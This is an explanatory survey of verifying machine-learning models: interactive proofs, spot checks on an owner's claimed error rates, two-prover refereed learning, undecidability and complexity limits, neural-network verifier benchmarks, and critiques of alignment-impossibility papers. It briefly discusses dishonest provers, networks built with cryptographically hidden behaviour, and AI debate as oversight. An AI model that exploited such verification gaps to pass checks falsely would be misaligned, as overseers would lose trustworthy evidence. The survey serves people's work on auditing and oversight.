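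The verifier needs the values of f on chosen strings for this too, so it again hides a random example among its queries to the prover. Gur and colleagues use the same technique for k-juntas, functions that depend on at most k of the n input bits. The verifier needs 2^k · poly(k, 1/ε) examples, while the number the honest prover uses also grows with log n.

They also study constant-depth circuits with AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. Before their work, nobody knew how to learn this class efficiently from random examples, even when some circuit in it fits the labels perfectly. With a prover that can query f, the prover and verifier both run in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial in n. The guarantee is weaker because the verifier's error may exceed the minimum by a factor polynomial in log n. The minimum must also not be too close to zero.

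### Polynomial-size circuits

When a fixed function determines the labels, the verifier can also need very few labelled examples for far richer classes. In what Goldwasser and colleagues call *query delegation*, the verifier draws as many unlabelled inputs as a learner would need, mixes in a few inputs whose labels it already knows, and asks the prover to label them all. It rejects if the prover gets any of the known labels wrong, and otherwise learns from the whole set. If the prover falsifies 2.5% of the labels, 119 hidden examples catch it with probability 95%, even if the set contains 100 million inputs. A learner that picks the function with the fewest errors on the set can tolerate the few false labels that may escape detection.

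This does not contradict the √d/ε² bound, whose proof requires that the same input can receive different labels on different draws. For example, two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, in which case there is no function from records to outcomes for the prover to query.

In query delegation the verifier still has to do the learning itself. For polynomial-size circuits this is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, because they include pseudorandom functions. Gur and colleagues delegate this step as well. The prover finds the circuit with the fewest errors on the sample and proves with the GKR protocol, an interactive proof for long computations, that it searched correctly. Their result holds for every input distribution, and the verifier's output is itself a polynomial-size circuit. The costs are very different for the different resources:

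- The verifier needs only on the order of 1/ε labelled examples, regardless of the size of the circuits.
- The verifier runs in time polynomial in n/ε, which also limits the number of unlabelled inputs it can draw.
- The honest prover has unlimited computing power. If the circuits have 1,000-bit descriptions, an exhaustive search covers 2^1000 of them.

This method applies to any finite class, including the specially constructed one for which proper verification takes on the order of d examples. Every label in the argument for that requirement is 1, so the verifier still needs on the order of d unlabelled inputs, even if it needs hardly any labels.

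With this result, the verifier's limited computing power is no longer an obstacle, provided that someone else has enough. Gur and colleagues call PAC verification with unlimited provers degenerate because it works for every class. For a real company selling a model, finding the best circuit is the harder problem.

### Certificates that any user can check

In an interactive protocol, the prover has to answer each verifier separately, which a company with many customers may not want to do. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes how the company can instead publish its model once, with a certificate that every user can check on their own data.

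The method covers algorithms that learn from averages over the distribution, such as the average gradient at each step of gradient descent. The choice of each average may depend on the estimates of earlier ones. A learner that estimates all k averages from one sample therefore risks overfitting to that sample, and the best known methods use on the order of √k/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to keep every estimate accurate to within τ.

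The certificate lists the answers to the algorithm's questions. A user reruns the algorithm with these answers to recover the questions, then checks every answer on a fresh sample. Because the questions don't depend on the fresh sample, on the order of log(k)/τ² examples are enough to check k answers to within τ. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 64,500 examples are enough to estimate 10,000 averages to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, compared with 18,400 for a single average.

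The guarantee holds even if the user's data come from a different distribution than the company's. If the certificate passes, the model is probably one that the algorithm could have produced from the user's own distribution. For randomized algorithms, Ngo and Kim's guarantee also requires cryptographic assumptions and applies only if the algorithm draws fresh randomness a limited number of times.

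Such a certificate compares the model with what one algorithm would achieve. Mutreja and Shafer introduced this definition because many popular algorithms have no proof that they find a nearly optimal function. If the algorithm performs poorly, a model can pass and still be far from the best in its class.

Verifying that a model is close to the best in its class still takes many questions when the verifier can ask only for averages and the prover sees what it asks. Ngo and Kim show that, for a class of VC dimension d, the number of questions must be exponential in √d. With fewer, the verifier could check all the answers on a single sample smaller than the √d/ε² lower bound, which is impossible.

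## Checking a model's score with help from its owner or from rivals

A regulator or customer often only wants to know a model's score, such as how often its answers are wrong or harmful. An overseer can estimate this average from a random sample, but a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 samples, and each may need a person to judge the output or a laboratory to run an experiment. The overseer can pass most of this work to the model's owner, or to two rivals, without having to trust them.

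### Spot checks on the owner's scores

An *interactive proof of proximity* is a property test in which an untrusted prover helps the verifier. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies such proofs to model scores. It counts the work of drawing an input separately from the work of evaluating it, which means running the model and judging its output.

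Suppose an owner claims that a chatbot answers 20% of questions wrongly. The verifier wants to accept if the true rate is within ε_c = 0.01 of the claim and reject if it is more than ε_f = 0.03 away. In between, either decision will do. The difference g = ε_f − ε_c, here 0.02, is the *tolerance gap*. The simplest protocol has four steps:

1. The verifier draws m questions at random and sends them to the owner.
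2. The owner evaluates the model on every question and returns all m scores, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
3. The verifier rejects if the average score differs from the claim by more than ε_c + g/4, here 0.015.
4. The verifier picks some of the questions at random, evaluates the model on them itself, and rejects if any of the owner's scores is false.

If the sample contains m = 8 ln(2/δ)/g² items, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the model's error rate on it is within g/4 of its overall rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 5%, m is about 73,800. If the overall rate is more than 0.03 from the claim, the rate on the sample is then more than 0.025 from it. To pass, the owner must report scores that average within 0.015 of the claim, which requires falsifying more than 1% of them. The verifier finds a false score with probability 95% by checking 299 scores at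 random. The verifier therefore rejects a true claim at most 5% of the time and accepts a false one at most 10% of the time.

Working alone, the verifier could settle the claim by evaluating 18,400 outputs. With the owner's help, it draws four times as many questions but evaluates only 299 outputs. In general, the protocol needs on the order of 1/g² samples and 1/g evaluations. The owner must finalize the model before the verifier draws the sample, and return every score before learning which ones the verifier will check.

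The function class affects neither number, because the verifier only compares reported scores with real ones. The same method works for any measure built from a few averages, such as a comparison of approval rates in two groups, which uses four averages. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) uses similar spot checks to estimate how training data influence a model, and reduces the verifier's work from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε².

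### How far the owner's help can go

Couteau and colleagues prove that the verifier must draw on the order of 1/g² samples, no matter how many messages it exchanges or outputs it evaluates. Suppose the owner claims an error rate of 20%, which counts as acceptable if the true rate is 21% but false if it is 25%. If the true rate is 25%, a dishonest owner can send the same messages that an honest owner would send if it were 21%. The verifier then has to tell the two rates apart from its own samples, as if distinguishing two biased coins.

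The bound applies when both rates lie between some α and 1 − α, and it requires at least

α(1 − α)(1 − 4δ)² / (2g²)

samples if each kind of error has probability at most 2δ. In the example this comes to only 133. The theorem therefore establishes how the cost grows as g shrinks, but leaves a wide margin below the 73,800 samples of the protocol.

The verifier also needs on the order of 1/g evaluations, and the verifier and honest owner together need on the order of 1/g². The proof of the first bound resembles the adversary argument. It takes a model that satisfies the claim and adds errors on a further fraction 1.5g of all inputs. If the owner sends the messages it would send for the original model, the verifier can detect the change only by evaluating the model on an input where an error was added. These bounds assume that ε_f is at most 1/4 and that there are at least 1/g² possible inputs.

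Some risk of rejecting a true claim is also unavoidable. If the claimed rate is well away from 0 and 1 and the tolerances are fixed, a protocol that never rejects a true claim must have the verifier and honest owner evaluate a constant fraction of all inputs.

### Generated test questions

The bound on samples applies when each sample is a fresh draw from a real population. If the questions come from a public program that turns a random seed into a question, the verifier can choose the seeds and send the owner a short formula that determines all of them. The owner generates and evaluates every question, while the verifier generates only those it checks, so the amount it needs of each resource is on the order of 1/g.

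The formula's seeds are only pairwise independent, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. Under a weaker inequality, the owner in the example needs 200,000 questions, but the verifier still generates and evaluates only 299.

Many auditors can also share one set of questions. The owner first fixes the model, and then a public random value, such as a lottery result, determines the seeds. Supporting k claims about the model at once takes m = 8 ln(2k/δ)/g² questions. For 100 claims, that is about 166,000 questions, little more than twice the number for one claim. Each auditor must still keep its own spot checks secret until the owner has answered.

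The result applies to the generated questions, which may differ from those of real users. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is τ, the overall error rate can differ by at most τ. For a group that makes up a share β of the generated data, the error rate can differ by up to 2τ/(β − τ). With τ = 0.005, the overall rate can be off by half a percentage point, while the bound for a group with a 5% share is 22 points. The protocols do not check τ, and checking it may take a large sample of real data.

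### Evaluators who disagree

When people judge the outputs, the owner's reviewers and the verifier's reviewers may score the same answer differently. Let κ be the *mean mismatch*, the average difference between their scores. For yes-or-no scores this is the share of outputs on which they disagree. The claim concerns the scores of the owner's reviewers, but the verifier can consult only its own. To the verifier, a true claim can look wrong by an extra κ, and a false claim can look closer to the truth by κ. The usable gap therefore shrinks to

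η = g − 2κ.

With g = 0.02 and a mismatch of 0.005, η is 0.01. The verifier needs on the order of 1/η² samples and g/η² evaluations, four times as many of each as the same protocol needs without mismatch. With the constants in the proof and a 5% error probability, that is about 1.75 million samples and 26,300 evaluations. A verifier working alone would need about 73,800 evaluations, so the owner's help still saves nearly two thirds of them.

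The verifier can no longer reject at the first discrepancy, so it counts discrepancies and rejects if they occur on more than 1% of checks. Ignoring sampling error, an honest owner's scores disagree with the verifier's on at most 0.5% of checks, but if the owner's claim is false, they must disagree on at least 1.5%.

To keep messages short, the owner reports only the total score for the sample. For each check, the owner splits the sample into two halves and states a total for each. The verifier picks a half at random, and they repeat the process on that half until one question remains. If the overall total is off by 1.5% of the sample size, a check ends in a discrepancy at least 1.5% of the time. The method extends a check in *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023) to scores on which the two sides may differ.

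If κ exceeds g/2, no protocol works for yes-or-no scores, even with unlimited resources. Suppose the two sets of reviewers may disagree on up to 5% of answers, and the verifier's reviewers call 20% harmful. The owner's reviewers might call anywhere from 15% to 25% harmful, and the verifier cannot find out which. This disagreement limits how precisely anyone can certify a score, so the gap in this example must be at least ten percentage points, however large the sample. The verifier also has to get a bound on κ from elsewhere, because the protocol takes it as given.

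### Two rivals, one of them honest

With only the owner's help, the verifier catches a lie when a spot check lands on it, but a rival who knows the truth can point to the lie directly. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a verifier that consults two competing provers, at least one of whom is honest, without knowing which.

Their main example is a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. Finding the ground truth for a single protein may require an expensive laboratory experiment. About 15,000 random proteins are enough to choose, with 95% confidence, a model whose error rate is at most two percentage points above that of the better one. The researcher sends the list of proteins to both provers, who run the experiments and report the results. If the reports agree, they are correct, because one prover is honest. If they differ on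 some protein, the researcher runs that one experiment, identifies the liar, and then uses only the other prover's results.

The verifier therefore makes at most one query to the ground truth. The number of queries again does not depend on the function class, because both models are given. The same comparison can refute a claim that a model is the best in its class, but only if the rival has found a better function.

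The guarantee fails if both provers give the same false answer. Canetti and colleagues suggest that such protocols often still work when both provers are self-interested but have opposing goals, as in debates between AI systems judged by people. They cite a commercial system that uses a related protocol to reward provers for telling the truth.

Adding provers helps much less when all of them may lie. In *Verification of Statistical Properties*, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) show that checking whether a distribution over k values is uniform then takes on the order of √k samples, even with several provers who know the distribution. But a single prover can show that a distribution is far from uniform while the verifier uses only a constant number of samples. For instance, the verifier can secretly toss a coin to decide whether to show the prover a sample from the distribution or a uniformly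 random value, then ask which it was. If the distribution is nearly uniform, the prover can do little better than guess.

### When failures are very rare

Suppose an owner claims that a model never fails, and the verifier wants to reject the claim if the model fails on more than one input in a million. The 1/g² bound does not apply, because the claimed rate is 0. By the 3/m rule, about three million tests without a failure are enough. But the owner's help hardly reduces the number of tests the verifier must evaluate itself, because an owner who hides failures can send the same messages as the owner of a flawless model.

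If a model has any failures, an honest rival who knows them all can name one, and the verifier can confirm it with a single evaluation. If the rival names none, the verifier can conclude that the model never fails. The verifier therefore needs at most one evaluation to check even a claim about every input, whatever the function class, but only because the rival has already searched the whole input space.

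Comparing two models raises the same problem when they disagree on, say, one input in a trillion. The verifier may want a guarantee that the model it chooses has an error rate at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. Only the disagreements matter, since elsewhere the models are right or wrong together. With yes-or-no outputs, exactly one model is wrong on each disagreement. If one model makes more than twice as many errors as the other, it is wrong on more than two thirds of the disagreements, weighted by probability. However rare the disagreements are, a random sample of 54 of them is then enough to identify the better model with 95% confidence, and about 2,640 are enough if one model makes only 10% more errors.

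Canetti and colleagues use *certifiable sampling* to find these disagreements. The verifier and provers list all inputs in a fixed order, and the verifier must be able to look up the probability of any input.

1. The verifier obtains the total probability T of all disagreements.
2. It picks a random number p between 0 and T.
3. Each prover adds up the probabilities of the disagreements in order and names the one at which the running total reaches p.
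4. The verifier obtains the running total just before the named input and checks that p falls within that input's own share.

The verifier obtains each total by a method called *certifiable sum*. One prover states the total and the separate totals for inputs beginning with 0 and inputs beginning with 1. If the overall total is false, at least one of the separate totals is also false, and the honest rival identifies a false one. The first prover then splits that half in the same way. For 300-bit inputs, 300 steps lead to a single input, which the verifier checks directly. The provers then swap roles, and the verifier accepts a total that passes this process.

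For example, ten-bit filters with cut-offs 768 and 770 disagree only on 768 and 769. A prover who claims they disagree on three strings must make a false claim about a single string after ten steps. The verifier refutes it by running both filters on that string. The provers can also supply the ground truth for the sampled disagreements. If the verifier settles the first dispute itself, it needs only one query in the whole procedure.

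For graded scores, where one input may account for most of a model's loss, the verifier samples inputs in proportion to how far apart the models' outputs are. The guarantee then weakens from a factor of 1 + ε to 3 + ε.

The method works only if the verifier can choose where to query the ground truth and can look up probabilities. If it instead sees the ground truth only on random examples, and the models disagree on a single input that is drawn with probability η, a dishonest prover can act as though the wrong model were perfect. The verifier cannot refute this until it draws that input, so it needs on the order of 1/η examples, even if the opposing prover is honest. The same bound holds if the verifier can choose its queries but knows the distribution only through samples.

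A relative guarantee can require exponential work from the provers. If they can only query the models, and both models are single-point filters on d-bit strings, they may have to try on the order of 2^d strings to find a disagreement. Publishing the models' code does not remove the difficulty in general. For example, one can build two models from the same logical formula. One outputs 1 when the formula is true and the first input bit is 1, and the other outputs 1 when the formula is true and the first bit is 0. One of the two is then secretly chosen as the ground truth.

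If some input makes the formula true, the models differ, and the verifier must usually pick the one chosen as the ground truth, because its error rate is zero and the other's is higher than any fixed multiple of zero. If no input makes the formula true, the models are identical and the verifier can only guess. Anyone could therefore decide whether the formula can be true by simulating all three parties on a computer. This problem, 3-SAT, is NP-complete, and computer scientists widely believe that it takes exponential time in the worst case. If so, the provers or the verifier must take exponential time too.

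The function class can reduce the provers' work. If each model depends on at most j known input bits, the provers need to try at most 2^(2j) settings of the bits that affect either model. For j = 10, that is about a million settings, even if the inputs have 300 bits.

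## Verifying programs and neural networks from their code

A program's full code determines exactly which function it computes, so an overseer who has the code has no look-alike functions to rule out. Working out what that function does can still be hard or even impossible. The class matters here because it is the set of programs that a single verification method has to handle.

### Rice's theorem

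In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has it. A property is *behavioural*, or semantic, if it depends only on which inputs the program answers and what answers it gives. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never outputs 1" meets both conditions. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not behavioural, and can be checked by counting the lines.

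The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this question correctly for all programs. If one did, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

Suppose an algorithm could decide, for every program, whether it never outputs 1. Given any program M and input w, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on w, and outputs 1 if M halts. The new program outputs 1 if and only if M halts on w, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem.

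The general proof, which Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reproduces in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, changes only the last step. Let P be any non-trivial behavioural property, and suppose that a program that never answers anything lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let Q be some program that has P. On input y, the new program does the following:

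1. It runs M on w and discards the result.
2. If M stops, it runs Q on y and returns Q's answer.

If M stops on w, the new program behaves exactly like Q, so it has P. If M runs forever, the new program never answers, so it lacks P. Deciding P for every program would again solve the halting problem.

The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program could search all positive whole numbers for a solution of xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ with n above 2, and output 1 if it finds one. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that this program never outputs 1. The theorem also does not apply to every smaller class of programs. If every program is a cut-off filter that states its cut-off in the first line, an overseer only has to read that line. A method can also handle all programs if it may sometimes answer "don't know".

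The proof also relies on programs that might run forever. If input length and running time are limited, an overseer can in principle decide every behavioural property by running the program on every input, although this may take far too long to finish.

### What simple questions cost

For classes of programs that always stop, the useful question is how the computation needed to verify a property grows with the size of the program. An overseer can check that a lookup table has no entry equal to 1 by reading all N entries. White-box access is no better than query access here, because the code is the list of answers.

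Shorter descriptions can be harder to analyse. In a *ReLU network*, each unit computes s, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and hidden units output max(0, s). Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for such a network, deciding whether any input in a bounded region gives outputs that satisfy a set of linear inequalities is NP-complete. The inequalities can describe a violation, such as a score above some limit.

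One can see the difficulty by translating 3-SAT, the problem of whether a logical formula can be true, into a network with one hidden layer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark built this way in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For a clause such as "a or b or not c", a hidden unit can compute max(0, c − a − b). When the variables are 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

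The inputs could be fractions, so the network needs a second output to exclude them. For each variable x between 0 and 1, two more hidden units are used to compute x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The second output is the sum of these values. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses becomes a network with 700 hidden units. If 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, verifying ReLU networks does too.

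This result concerns the hardest networks. At the 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100 benchmark networks of this kind, which had up to 100 variables each and an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Random formulas may be much easier than the worst ones, but cryptography can be used to build networks with hidden behaviour that no efficient algorithm can find by inspecting them.

The claim being checked can also make verification hard. In a *finite-state system*, such as a lift controller, checking that no forbidden state is reachable takes only a search through the states. Engineers often want to check richer claims in *linear temporal logic*, which describes behaviour over time, such as "every call is eventually followed by a visit to that floor". A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that checking such claims is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest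 problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The standard method translates the claim into an automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the claim.

Verification is even harder for transformers, the networks behind most language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that, for transformers that accept or reject words of any length, deciding whether one accepts any word at all is EXPSPACE-complete. This is the same as the "never outputs 1" question, and EXPSPACE-complete means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same words is equally hard. These results rule out a polynomial-time method for either problem, and they don't depend on any unproved assumption.

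The difficulty arises because a small transformer can check complex conditions on a word. It can accept only words that list all N-bit numbers in order, with a symbol beside each, using attention to check that every number follows the one before. The list then works like a computer memory with 2^N cells. A transformer of modest size can check a record of a whole computation on such a memory, and this lets it reject every word shorter than about 2^(2^N) symbols. At N = 10, that is 2^1024, which is also the number of possible ten-bit filters.

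Their theorem concerns *unique hard attention*, in which each attention head copies information from the single position with the highest score. Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over many positions. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends the simplification as a stepping stone and notes that real transformers often concentrate on very few positions. A bigger difference is that deployed models have a maximum input length. If that length is at most polynomial in the size of the transformer, finding an accepted word is only an NP problem, because anyone can check a proposed word by running the transformer on it.

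The table orders the results by computational difficulty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the last four as computational limits on verifying AI systems.

| Class | Question | Cost of deciding it |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables with N entries | Does any input give output 1? | N steps |
| ReLU networks | Does any input in a bounded region give outputs that satisfy certain linear inequalities? | NP-complete |
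| Finite-state systems | Does every run satisfy a temporal-logic formula? | PSPACE-complete |
| Unique-hard-attention transformers | Does the transformer accept any word, of any length? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| All programs | Does any input give output 1? | undecidable |

A class that can express more behaviours can still be easier to verify. Finite automata, which read a word one symbol at a time and are always in one of finitely many states, can recognize every set of words that these transformers can, and more. Yet checking whether an automaton accepts at least one word takes only an easy search through its states. The same check is harder for a transformer because a transformer can be doubly exponentially smaller than the smallest equivalent automaton. For an overseer who reads code, expressiveness therefore includes how compactly a class can describe behaviours, as well as which behaviours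 it can describe.

### Interval bounds on two hidden units

Practical verifiers avoid trying inputs one by one by computing with whole ranges of inputs at once. Suppose a filter takes a number x between −1 and 1, has two hidden units, and flags the input if its score exceeds 1.5:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), score = h₁ + h₂.

The score equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1 and the filter never flags anything. *Interval bound propagation* tries to prove this layer by layer:

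1. The number x lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
2. The number −x also lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The score is the sum of h₁ and h₂, so it lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound is *sound*, because no input has a score above 2. But it is too loose to prove that the score stays below 1.5. The method doesn't account for both units depending on the same x, so it allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

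Splitting the range, or *branching*, solves the problem. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so the score is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is always 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so the score is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves that the score never exceeds 1.

Branching can require a lot of computation. Suppose a filter has 60 inputs, each with its own pair of hidden units as above, and raises a flag if the total score exceeds 90. The true maximum is 60, but interval bounds give 120. Splitting one input's range at 0 lowers the bound by 1 in both resulting cases. To bring the bound down to 90, the verifier needs 30 splits along every branch, which produces 2^30 cases, or about a billion.

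Better bounds reduce the need for branching. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give the standard way to bound a unit by a straight line. If the weighted sum s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

max(0, s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

In the small filter, this gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms, which proves without any branching that the score is at most 1. The same bounds directly prove that the large filter's score is at most 60.

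A *complete* verifier can prove every true claim, if it has enough time. One way to achieve this is to keep splitting the problem into branches until, within each branch, every hidden unit is either always zero or never cut off. The network is then linear in each branch, so linear programming gives its exact maximum there. With k hidden units there can be up to 2^k branches, although good bounds often settle the claim for large groups of them at once. Straight-line bounds without branching are sound and fast but incomplete.

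### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual neural-network verification competition gives each tool a network, a claim about it and a time limit. The tool must prove the claim, find a counterexample or give up. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimized linear bounds with branching, won the July 2026 competition. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool from Anthropic.

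The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per claim. The claims cover only small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel, so proving them does not establish how the network behaves on any other image.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Two vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, but the verifier α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of 200 claims that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 would not alter the label. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so it may not expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

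Claims about every possible input were mainly about much smaller networks. One benchmark tests whether a control system remains safe when it starts from any state in its range. The benchmark's networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and three tools solved all 12 problems.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 claims about each. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 still reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer. This training also reduced accuracy. Two of the classifiers had to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They labelled only about 57% of the images correctly, and the verifier could certify about 35%.

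*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends bound propagation to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether small changes to the numbers that represent a text can change the word or word fragment the model predicts next. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. However, it multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, because a factor of 1.5 had allowed some false certificates. The higher factor produced no false certificates in 450 tests, which is evidence that it works but not a proof.

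Verifiers can also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, on which even α,β-CROWN received one penalty. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks run on rounded numbers, so a claim that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may fail in practice. The organizers hope eventually to require a proof with each positive verdict, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

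### Impossibility arguments about alignment

Several papers in 2026 used such results to argue that nobody can verify *alignment*, the property that an AI system acts as people intend. Their conclusions depend on what the verifier is allowed to see and how many systems a single method must cover.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues for a trilemma: no verification method can at once be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one) and fast (it runs in polynomial time). Agarwal calls the two reasons for this the semantic barrier and the statistical barrier.

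The semantic barrier consists of the results in the table. Deciding alignment is NP-hard for the class of all ReLU networks and undecidable for the class of all programs. Agarwal concedes that the undecidability result does not cover language models with a limited context window and limited numerical precision. For those models, the argument relies on NP-hardness, which applies to a method that must handle every network and does not establish how hard any particular network is to verify.

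The statistical barrier is a form of the adversary argument. A fast verifier can make only a limited number of queries. If the class always contains an aligned and a misaligned system that agree on those queries, a sound verifier must reject both. This argument holds for a verifier that can only query, but Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and the proof does not account for what such a verifier could learn by reading the parameters.

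In Agarwal's own example, a system outputs 1 on every number above a cut-off θ between 0 and 1, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier who can read θ can decide this with one comparison. For a verifier who can only query the system, a single query at 0.05 is nearly enough. If the output is 1, θ must be below 0.05, so the only aligned system the verifier fails to certify is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal derives a larger gap between the two kinds of access by moving the 0.05 limit after the verifier has chosen its queries, but a verifier normally knows which claim it is checking.

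If P equalled NP, meaning that every NP problem had a fast algorithm, a verifier that can read a ReLU network's parameters could be sound, complete and fast when checking linear claims over bounded regions. Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain in that case, which is wrong for such a verifier.

Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval bound propagation certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area, but was inconclusive at 64% and above. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but it mainly shows how loose interval bounds are without branching, since complete verifiers can easily handle a network this small.

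Gumbau Mezquita goes further and argues that no system can be both generally intelligent and verifiably safe. For fixed systems, the argument uses Rice's theorem when inputs are unlimited. When hardware is finite, it uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide which logical statements hold in all finite structures. This step assumes that a safety guarantee must cover hardware of every finite size. With any upper limit on hardware size, only finitely many configurations remain and the theorem no longer applies. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide safety for any one finite system, though the search may be infeasible.

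The rest of the argument concerns systems that rewrite their own code. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to show that, under a broad class of rewriting rules, no algorithm can decide for all programs whether the next version is safe exactly when the current one is. The paper concludes from this that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe after its next change. That does not follow for every rule in the class. If a rule replaces every program with the same unsafe one, the next version of a safe system is always unsafe, and an algorithm can predict this correctly by giving the same answer every time.

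Contrary to another of the paper's conclusions, lasting safety can be certified for some systems whose behaviour never stops changing. For example, if version t of a system answers every input with t + 2, its behaviour changes with every version, but a one-line proof shows that no version outputs 1. As with fixed programs, the undecidability result rules out a method that works for all self-modifying systems, but proofs about particular ones remain possible.

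Großmann makes a more modest technical claim than the paper's title suggests. The paper cites the complexity results and both of Agarwal's barriers, but adds that worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. According to Großmann, they limit the prospects for a general procedure that certifies alignment in open-ended use. Much of the paper's argument rests instead on the difficulty of defining alignment.

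### Systems built with a proof

Rice's theorem applies when an overseer must check whatever program it is given. Engineers can avoid this problem by writing only programs that come with a proof. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting from a small set of components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This produces infinitely many systems with the property, even though no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program has it.

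In the simplest design, a checking program stands between the model and the user:

1. The model produces an output.
2. A *judge function* receives the input and the output and either approves or rejects the output.
3. If the judge approves, the user receives the output. Otherwise the user receives a default output that the judge is known to approve.

Every output that reaches the user then has the judge's approval. The proof does not depend on how the model works, so it is equally short for a cut-off filter and for a network with a trillion parameters. For example, an engineer can add a final step that replaces any score above 1.5 with 1.5. The score then provably never exceeds 1.5, and the proof needs no interval bounds or branching. This guarantee covers a universal claim and holds for any function class, whereas Trakhtenbrot's and Rice's theorems concern the analysis of arbitrary systems.

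The design requires a model that always stops, since the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, but an AI agent may run the network in an endless loop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop. A judge that checks one output at a time also cannot guarantee that a series of individually harmless actions will not cause damage together.

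This approach can also make a system less useful, because one that always gives the default output satisfies the judge perfectly. *Proof-carrying code*, in which a program must supply a proof of safety before anyone runs it, has a similar drawback. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an AI system under this rule could not take a safe action if the proof was too long for the checker to accept.

### When the specification misses what people want

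A proof covers only the claim as stated. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge function already captures human values and preferences, but they acknowledge that defining such a function is the main practical difficulty. If the judge approves a harmful output, the system can deliver it without violating its guarantee.

In one of the competition's benchmarks, the formal claim is far from the original aim. Its designers wanted chatbots to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. They took example questions, produced variants with altered characters, words and phrasing, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The formal claim is that a small network gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box containing a question's variants. Across this task and a similar one about medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080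 claims and refuted the other 662.

Even when the claim is proven, much of the aim remains unverified. A user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so the network can violate the claim even if it handles every user's question correctly. The proof also does not cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

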